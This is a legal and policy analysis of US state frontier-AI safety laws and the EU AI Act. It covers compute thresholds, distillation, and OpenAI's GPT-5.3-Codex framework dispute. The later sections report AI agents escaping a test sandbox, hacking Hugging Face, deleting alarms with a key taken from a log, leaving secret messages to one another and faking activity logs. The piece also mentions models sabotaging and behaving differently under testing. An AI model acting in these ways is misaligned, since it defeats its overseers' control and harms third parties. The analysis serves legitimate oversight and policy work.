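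The March amendment weakened the RAISE Act more by removing a ban on dangerous models than by changing its definitions. The December text barred large developers from using or releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and required safeguards against such a risk. The amended law instead relies, like SB 53, on disclosure and on companies following their own frameworks. A company's claim to comply with the RAISE Act therefore became a weaker assurance in March, though a customer who remembered the original law might not realise it. The maximum penalties also fell, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.

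Cooley also lists a yearly independent audit and whistleblower protection as losses, but the text that passed the legislature contains neither. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that both were in the bill as introduced and were dropped before the final version. The National Law Review article made the opposite mistake by describing the cost floor and the distillation clause as part of the amended law.

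### What Illinois added

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as part of an "emerging patchwork" of state rules, while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a common model emerging. The second description fits the definitions better, because a developer will almost always have the same status in California, New York and Illinois, although its duties vary more between them.

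| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
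| Public list of registered large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly third-party audit | No | No | Yes |
| Main civil penalty for large developers, at most | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The main new requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is that a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and public statements, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

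These rules concern frontier models, so an auditor has no duty to examine a company's other models, however capable they are. A company with one model above 10^26 FLOP and ten below it could truthfully say that it had passed its Illinois audit, even if the auditor had examined only the first. Customers who use the other ten would learn little about them from the audit.

Few of the biggest developers could avoid all three laws by leaving a state. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

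### Equal ability, unequal compute

Two models with the same abilities can fall on different sides of the 10^26 threshold. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026) attributes this to more efficient training, techniques such as distillation, and models that do much of their computing when they answer a question.

Efficiency matters more each year. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. October 2023, when President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 threshold, was 38 months ago. If the trend continued, a developer could now match a 10^26 model of that time with

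10^26 ÷ 2^(38/8) ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

which is below even the EU's threshold. The trend is uncertain, and it may not hold for dangerous abilities in particular. But even if efficiency improved at half that rate, the figure would be about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a fifth of the American threshold.

Compute spent on answers does not count towards the threshold. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and more steps often produce a better answer. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion active parameters would use 2 × 10^14 FLOP on a short answer of 1,000 tokens, and a hundred times as much on an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning. An attacker who requested ten thousand of the longer answers would use 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or one five-hundred-thousandth of the state threshold. The model's legal status would be the same whether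 users ran it on a problem for a second or a day, though it might solve much harder problems in a day.

### A distilled model below the line

Distillation is the hardest of these cases to defend, because a developer can use it to move abilities from a covered model to one that isn't covered. Suppose a large developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

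This is a frontier model in all three states. The developer then uses it as the "teacher" for a smaller "student", which has 100 billion parameters and learns from 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

The teacher wrote one trillion of those tokens, which took

2 × (400 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

Even including the compute used to generate the teacher's text, the student's total is 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 7 per cent of the threshold. If the student performs as well as its teacher in tests of hacking and biology, the developer must still publish a transparency report, with a summary of the risks, only for the teacher. Its safety framework does not have to cover the student either.

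The developer could truthfully advertise the student as "not a frontier model under California law". Using this to reassure customers that the student could not carry out a cyberattack would be safety-washing that SB 53's drafters would not have intended. SB 53's ban on misleading statements probably would not help, because it concerns catastrophic risk from frontier models. General laws against deceptive advertising might help.

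A distilled model does not always match the model it was trained to imitate. DeepSeek reported that its 32-billion-parameter distillation of R1 solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. On a test of graduate-level science, the scores were 62.1 and 71.5 per cent. The distilled model was far easier to run on modest hardware, however, because R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time. R1 was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so California's law would not have covered either model.

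New York's original clause would have covered the student in the worked example. At the prices used earlier, its training would have cost about $6.7 million, above the $5 million threshold. A student half that size, trained on the same data, would have cost $3.4 million and would not have been covered. Generating the data with the teacher would not have brought it over the threshold, because the law counted only the cost of the final training run. The law also defined distillation as a form of supervised learning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. A developer might therefore have argued that the clause did not apply if the teacher only graded the student's answers during reinforcement learning.

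The Center for Data Innovation mentions distillation alongside pruning, which removes parameters from a trained model, and quantization, which stores them with fewer digits. The state laws probably treat these techniques differently. A pruned model is a modified version of the original, so the original's training compute should count. A distilled model can start from random parameters and learn only from the original's outputs, and then the wording about modifying "a preceding foundation model" does not fit. Two small models with the same abilities and the same ancestor could therefore differ in legal status because of how the developer made them.

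### Should the teacher's compute count?

The argument for counting the teacher's compute is that the student's abilities came partly from the teacher's training. If that training deserved scrutiny because of what it might produce, so does a cheaper model with the same abilities. Counting the teacher's compute would also be easy when one company trained both models, since the company would know both totals.

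Applying the rule would be much harder when the teacher model belongs to another company. A company that learns from a rival's closed model usually doesn't know how much compute the rival used, so it couldn't tell in advance whether its own model would be covered. The rule could also cover far too many models. A student model small enough to run on a phone might learn to write polite emails from a frontier model without gaining any dangerous abilities. And because AI-written text is now so common online, almost any new model learns something from earlier ones.

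New York's clause dealt with part of this by requiring the student to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher. That is sensible, but it requires testing the student, so the developer loses the certainty that makes compute thresholds attractive. The best compromise is probably to count the teacher's compute when the same company or an affiliate trained both models and the student comes close to the teacher on tests of dangerous abilities. This would not cover companies that distil a rival's model, so a state would also need an official who could designate such models, as the European Commission can.

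### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 FLOP. The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI's forecasts of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which means the number would double about every 13 months. Sexton cites a projection of 357 models above 10^25 FLOP by 2030, up from at least 30 in June 2025. If both forecasts hold, more than half of those models would also be above the American threshold of 10^26.

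These numbers are uncertain because developers rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI often has to estimate it from the hardware a company owns, the length of a training run or a model's performance. For many of the best closed models, outsiders can only guess. The state laws do not require developers to include training compute in their transparency reports. New York and Illinois will publish lists of large frontier developers, but not of their models. If a company releases a model without a transparency report, the public may be unable to tell whether the model is below the threshold or the company has broken the law.

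South Korea also uses 10^26 FLOP. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, places safety duties on developers of high-performance AI. Its decree defines such systems by cumulative training compute and by how advanced and risky they are. When the law took effect, the science ministry reportedly knew of no model, Korean or foreign, that met the test. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were trained with well over 10^26 FLOP. Either the other conditions excluded them or the ministry did not accept outsiders' estimates of compute. If no model qualifies, every developer can truthfully say that it has not neglected any of these duties.

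### The case for counting compute, and how to improve it

Compute still has practical advantages that no other test combines. A developer can calculate it from a few figures it already has, while a serious test of whether a model can help make a weapon may take experts weeks. The developer also knows before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold, so SB 53 can treat a company as a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past that point.

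Compute is also hard to fake. A developer could train a model to do badly on a capability test, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Performing 10^26 operations takes a great many chips and a lot of electricity, and the suppliers of both keep records. But those records help only if someone checks them, and none of the three states expressly requires developers to file their compute figures.

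The Center for Data Innovation argues that the thresholds lack a strong technical basis and that covering too many models imposes a "compliance tax" on harmless ones. The first criticism is fair. The second is weaker against the state laws than against the EU's, because a company with less than $500 million in revenue has few duties beyond publishing basic facts, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Even if 200 models exceed the threshold by 2030, many will probably belong to the same large companies, which can use one framework for all their models.

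The best defence of a compute threshold is that it should decide only which developers have to assess their models for danger, leaving the assessment to determine which models are dangerous. SB 53 partly works this way. A large frontier developer's framework must describe how it decides whether a frontier model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the company can then concentrate on the models that do. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes the related argument that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But efficient training and distillation make it more likely that a dangerous model will fall below the threshold and face no required test. A lower threshold would reduce that risk but waste some effort on harmless models.

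The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the federal testing centre, develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This would handle efficient and distilled models much better than a fixed compute threshold does. But someone would have to test models not yet known to be dangerous, and developers would find out later whether the law applied to them. Lawmakers could avoid most of these problems by keeping the compute threshold and adding the capability test as a second way for a model to be covered. Developers above 10^26 operations would still know their status early, and the government could concentrate its testing on the most capable models below that threshold.

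Another option is a threshold set relative to the largest training run. Epoch AI found that the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run should stay fairly steady, so regulators would not have to oversee hundreds of models. But a developer might not know how large its rivals' runs were. Worse, a model would no longer be covered once a bigger one appeared, even though it was no less dangerous.

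California could make a similar mistake with its fixed compute threshold. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53. It has to consider whether the test is simple, whether developers can determine their status before training, whether outsiders can verify the result, and whether the definitions match federal and international thresholds. These criteria all favour a compute threshold. The department is also meant to keep the term "frontier model" for models at the frontier, which points towards raising the threshold as the best models grow rather than lowering it as dangerous abilities require less compute.

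The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to pass them. New York's new office within the Department of Financial Services has broader rulemaking powers, but the 10^26 figure is in the statute, so the office probably could not lower it or cover distilled models again without another amendment.

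## GPT-5.3-Codex: a law that enforces the developer's own safety plan

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) leaves the content of a safety framework almost entirely to the company that writes it. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about a model that could, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. The law sets no minimum level of safety and requires no particular test.

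A company can also change its framework at any time. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but neither needs anyone's approval. The company must follow the version in force. If it doesn't, only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty.

The law bans misleading statements, including those a company makes about following its framework, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The duty to follow the framework has no such exception. A company that honestly misreads its own framework may therefore violate that duty even if its statements about following the framework were lawful.

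The first public dispute over these duties began five weeks after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex.

### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's plan for the most dangerous abilities its models might gain. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model has High capability in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit attackers, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

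A table in the framework matches each threshold with the harm it could lead to and the safeguards OpenAI will use. For High cybersecurity, one line requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) when OpenAI deploys a model internally at large scale. This line covers OpenAI's own use of the model, not misuse by customers, and does not mention autonomy.

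The column on harms includes a warning that a model might get past the monitoring and sandboxes (isolated environments) that OpenAI uses to control its models. The sentence containing this warning begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing them. OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether the quoted words also limit the duty in the column on safeguards.

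### The dispute of February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". However, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the release, states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "high" threshold. OpenAI could not rule it out, because the model had passed all three tests that the company uses as warning signs. In one test, where a model attacks a simulated computer network, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

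Further on, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could be read as requiring the safeguards against misalignment for every internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. It said it had meant them to apply when this capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, but it also had no robust test for it and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks that a model performs by typing commands into a computer.

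The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53", as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Its spokesperson said proxy tests had shown no long-range autonomy and internal experts had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that if the criteria were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. It also pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

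### Which reading is better

The line in the safeguards column supports the Midas Project's reading, and so does a rule elsewhere in the framework. OpenAI wrote that it would require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model has High capability in *any* tracked area. This rule is in the table row for long-range autonomy, so it presumably applies to models that have that ability. If so, it already covers an autonomous model that is good at hacking, and the separate line about cybersecurity adds almost nothing on OpenAI's reading. On the Midas Project's reading, that line adds a requirement for safeguards on a model that is good enough at hacking, even if nobody has shown that the model is autonomous.

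OpenAI's reading also has some support. The column's heading uses the word "guidelines", and the framework generally works by identifying plausible ways harm could happen and choosing safeguards for each. If a model can't act alone for long, one of those ways is much less plausible. The wording was also unclear to at least one careful reader long before the dispute. The April 2025 LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability, but added "probably".

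The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI might make to show that a misaligned model could not do severe harm. But OpenAI would normally make such a claim in what the framework calls a Safeguards Report, which sets out how well the safeguards work, what risk remains and where the evidence is weak. On this reading, OpenAI could have argued that the model lacked autonomy, but it had to do so in a report rather than use the point as a reason not to write one.

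That case would have been hard to make, because OpenAI used opposite standards of proof for the two abilities. It treated the model as High in hacking because it could not rule out that level of ability, but as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. The abilities overlap, since the framework's example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack that nobody directs, and OpenAI could not rule out that the model could automate an attack from start to finish.

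The test results were mixed. OpenAI itself thought the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one of them, the model set off so many alarms that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used the key to delete the alarms, and completed the attack. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a test by Irregular, a security company. OpenAI's simulated networks also had weaker defences than a real target would.

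Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely acted covertly but was much better at sabotage than earlier models. Apollo said such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do, as OpenAI's did. However, the tasks were short, and Apollo had told the model to commit the sabotage.

The Midas Project's reading of the framework is better, but OpenAI's is arguable. When a contract is ambiguous, courts often read it against the party that drafted it. SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks, so a company can break an unclear promise and later claim it meant something else.

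### What happened next

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California went to court in November 2026, after the far more serious Hugging Face intrusion, but no court has yet decided what the disputed clause means.

In that July incident, two later OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another AI company, reportedly working on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now that autonomy was no longer in doubt, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* The incident doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February, but it does show how soon a developer may have to act on a promise that depends on whether its models are autonomous.

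OpenAI has since adopted much of what its critics had asked for. It reported that it monitors every agentic use of its next model, Astra, including during training and testing, and that the monitors can trigger a security response to interrupt risky activity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says the new monitoring requires about 20 per cent more computing. A company that expects to need that much extra computing has a reason to prefer the narrower reading of a clause that might require such monitoring.

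OpenAI took longer to clarify the framework, promising in February to make its meaning explicit in future versions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI was still preparing another version and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the page for the April 2025 version.

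### One document for the law, another for the promises

Meanwhile, OpenAI had changed which document California enforces. On 28 May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of its own approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. The two documents describe dangerous hacking abilities in nearly the same words but differ in what OpenAI commits to do about them.

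| Cyber ability | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | "High": security controls, safeguards against misuse, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | "Tier 2": no specific safeguard |
| Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help | "Critical": halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | "Tier 3": no specific safeguard |

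The newer document replaces specific safeguards with a general commitment that OpenAI will take "appropriate" measures and will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above the level OpenAI decides is acceptable. If GPT-5.3-Codex had been released under this document, the Midas Project would have had no clause about misalignment to cite. It could have argued only that OpenAI's measures were not appropriate, which is much harder to prove.

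Anthropic had already split its safety commitments between two documents. According to the Midas Project, as reported in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, just before SB 53 took effect Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework that defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. In February 2026 Anthropic removed that policy's central commitment, to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure, but OpenAI faced a similar incentive when it judged whether GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous.

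Gallagher describes similar arguments at other companies. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026, an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google said it ran on. Google at first pointed to the evaluations of the older model, and later said it had done additional ones. In 2025, before SB 53 was in force, xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on one benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models.

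A law that punishes only broken promises gives companies a reason to be vague, because specific promises are easier to break. Keeping separate documents does not remove all the legal risk, since SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk in general. OpenAI could still be penalized for claiming to follow the Preparedness Framework when it doesn't. But it could openly abandon a safeguard in that framework without breaking any promise that California enforces.

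### Why California let companies write the rules

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts for a different approach. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, proposed to "trust but verify". SB 53 is meant to carry out the report's recommendations, and an analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as "very light-touch".

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach. It argues that lawmakers who act early may entrench ineffective rules, while waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed. Frontier companies have much of the relevant expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence. Officials can then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write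 better laws. Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, has similarly argued that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

One adviser and one writer have since joined companies that the law regulates, Ball at OpenAI and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic. Both did their work on the report before they moved, and the argument is serious in any case. A legislator who had tried in 2025 to specify a test for long-range autonomy would probably have chosen a bad one, since even OpenAI had no robust test a year later.

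The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports part of the defence. Outsiders could challenge OpenAI because it had published both a detailed promise and a frank account of what it had done. OpenAI was publishing such documents before SB 53 required them, but if it broke its promise, it may now also have violated the law. The dispute also gave legislators an example of a clause that needs tighter drafting.

SB 53 is weaker on verification. California receives confidential summaries of companies' assessments of the risks from internal use, but the law doesn't require anyone outside a company to check whether it followed its framework. An earlier draft would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to another analysis for the California State Assembly. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. Gallagher argues that even an audit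 won't help much if the company has set an easy standard for the auditor to apply.

### Was it safety-washing?

OpenAI said it was confident in its compliance, which is the kind of claim that a charge of safety-washing requires, and the claim was arguable. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, the claim would be false, and the case would be one of misrepresentation or an honest mistake instead of safety-washing.

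Whether the charge of safety-washing holds depends on the danger. It fails for the danger of criminals using the model to attack others, because OpenAI's safeguards made an attacker's work harder. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored users, restricted suspicious accounts and filtered dangerous requests and answers. These safeguards were imperfect. Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the filter and found six jailbreaks that worked on every example they tried, and the UK AI Security Institute developed one of its own in only about ten hours.

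SB 53 also covers a different danger, that a model will evade its developer's control. To guard against this, OpenAI had a system that reviewed the model's internal work after the fact. OpenAI thought the results suggested a low tendency towards misalignment, but acknowledged that such monitoring does not protect against harm in the way a Safeguards Report would require. If the model had been both autonomous and misaligned, complying with the framework as OpenAI understood it would have done little to stop the model. Nobody has shown that the model was autonomous or misaligned, so the charge remains unproven.

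The charge could be easier to prove under the newer framework. Suppose OpenAI omits the misalignment safeguards for a future model, truthfully announces that it complies with its California framework, and offers this as evidence that the model cannot escape OpenAI's control. If the model can escape, all three elements are present. This could happen without anyone planning to mislead, because keeping specific promises out of a document the state can enforce is ordinary, competent legal advice.

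## The Hugging Face intrusion: models that were never released

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the company's control during a test of how well they could hack. OpenAI had switched off its usual safety filters for the test. Agents built on the models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

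One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public with the filters on. At least one other was more capable, and OpenAI had not released it. Many of a developer's duties under frontier AI laws begin when it releases a model, so the intrusion was a test of how much these laws require before release.

### Catastrophic risk under SB 53

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the incident must also involve autonomous crime, loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction. The definition covers risks from developing and using a model as well as releasing it, so an unreleased model can pose a catastrophic risk.

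The intrusion involved two of these kinds of conduct, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without supervision and evaded their developer's control. It was not a catastrophe under SB 53, because the damage was far below $1 billion and no injuries were reported. But it may be evidence of a catastrophic risk, since the definition covers what a model could do as well as what it has done.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion

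A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The statute lists four kinds.

| Critical safety incident | Did the intrusion qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No |
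| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No, because there was no known injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Some summaries leave out the fourth kind of incident. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) listed only the first three, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* likewise described a duty to report only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI plainly had nothing to report under that description, but whether it had a duty to report is much less clear once the fourth kind is included.

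Deception counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED took this to exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reads the exclusion more narrowly, which fits the wording better. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI was not testing whether the models would deceive it or attack a real company.

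Arnold and Llerena were less sure about deception itself, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They thought "materially increased catastrophic risk" was the hardest part to satisfy, since most improvements in a model's abilities increase that risk somewhat and this incident was far from causing mass casualties. They concluded that the law arguably did not require a report.

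State officials agreed. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local also reported. Faking a log is hard to describe as anything but deceiving whoever monitors it, so these findings strengthened the case for a report.

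Whether a report was required still depends on the last condition. The best argument for a report is that SB 53 requires evidence of increased risk, not a catastrophe. Hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack for two and a half days without their developer noticing, which is a good reason to expect more damage from a future escape. The argument against is that a break-in at one technology company is little evidence of whether a model could cause $1 billion in damage. No court has decided the point, and OpenAI could reasonably rely on the view of the office that receives the reports.

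The legislature had chosen to narrow the duty. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. A narrow duty is sensible for a stolen laptop, but less so for a model that escapes its developer, because the state would learn about a dangerous loss of control only if it injured someone.

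Arnold and Llerena also point out that officials may need a report to find out whether an incident was reportable. Deception and increased risk are difficult to judge without details that only the developer has. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, and would let an agency revise the list of reportable incidents as it learns more.

The public might have learned nothing even from a mandatory report. Arnold and Llerena write that existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, far less than OpenAI disclosed voluntarily. SB 53 also exempts these reports from California's public records law, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

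Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the intrusion. He may be right, because SB 1047's reportable incidents included autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. But the bill also required the incident to increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about the size of the danger.

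### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
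- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An incident can qualify as serious without any deception by the model or any increase in catastrophic risk. Hugging Face probably isn't critical infrastructure, and the known damage to property was limited. The third outcome is more plausible because the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU. When KQED reported on the intrusion in July, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. If they accessed Europeans' personal data, the intrusion might have been a serious incident.

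The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, makes it harder to justify not reporting. It sets a five-day deadline for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes cyberattacks. A company could argue that a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's definition. Still, the case for reporting is stronger in the EU than in California, provided the Act applied to the models at all.

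### When a model is on the EU market

The Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on whether the provider has placed the model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The number of customers does not matter. A developer that gives a new model to ten selected partners has placed it on the EU market if one of them is a bank in Frankfurt that uses it for its business, but not if all ten are American companies using it in the United States.

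Access for testing is less clear. A European laboratory that examines a model for its developer is arguably providing a service rather than receiving a product. Under SB 53, which covers this case more directly, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

The EU rules on purely internal use are harder to apply. The Act exempts research before release, and Recital 97 in its preamble would also exempt internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines therefore treat internal use as placing a model on the market if either condition is not met. For example, a company that runs its paid translation service on a secret model has placed that model on the market, even though customers cannot use it directly.

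A hacking test in a company's own laboratory looks exempt. The exemption arguably ended when the agents broke into Hugging Face and affected other people's rights, but a duty that begins only after an escape does little to prevent one. Recital 97 states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. This supports reading the duties more broadly, though a recital can't override the Act's articles.

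The answer may therefore differ between the two models. Once OpenAI had put GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market, it had continuing duties for that model, which arguably extended to its own tests. For the unreleased model, the answer depends largely on whether OpenAI intended to release it in the EU. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, so a developer that plans an EU release can have duties before that release. A developer that keeps a model for itself probably has no such duties unless its internal use meets one of the Commission's conditions. Without those duties, the developer could truthfully report no serious incidents under the Act for its most dangerous model.

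Mission Local also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May. The AI Office could not have fined OpenAI at the time of either incident because its full enforcement powers began only on 2 August.

### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November under two older laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal wrong that affects the community at large, and that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers deceptive business practices.

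According to Bonta, OpenAI told the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while removing their protections and running them in an inadequately monitored environment with known kinds of danger. OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

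Bonta also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reported that, at a press conference, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". A loss of control may be much less serious than breaking into a company, so the figure should not be read as a count of break-ins. But Bonta alleges that in other incidents, agents gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases holding health information, and a swarm obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

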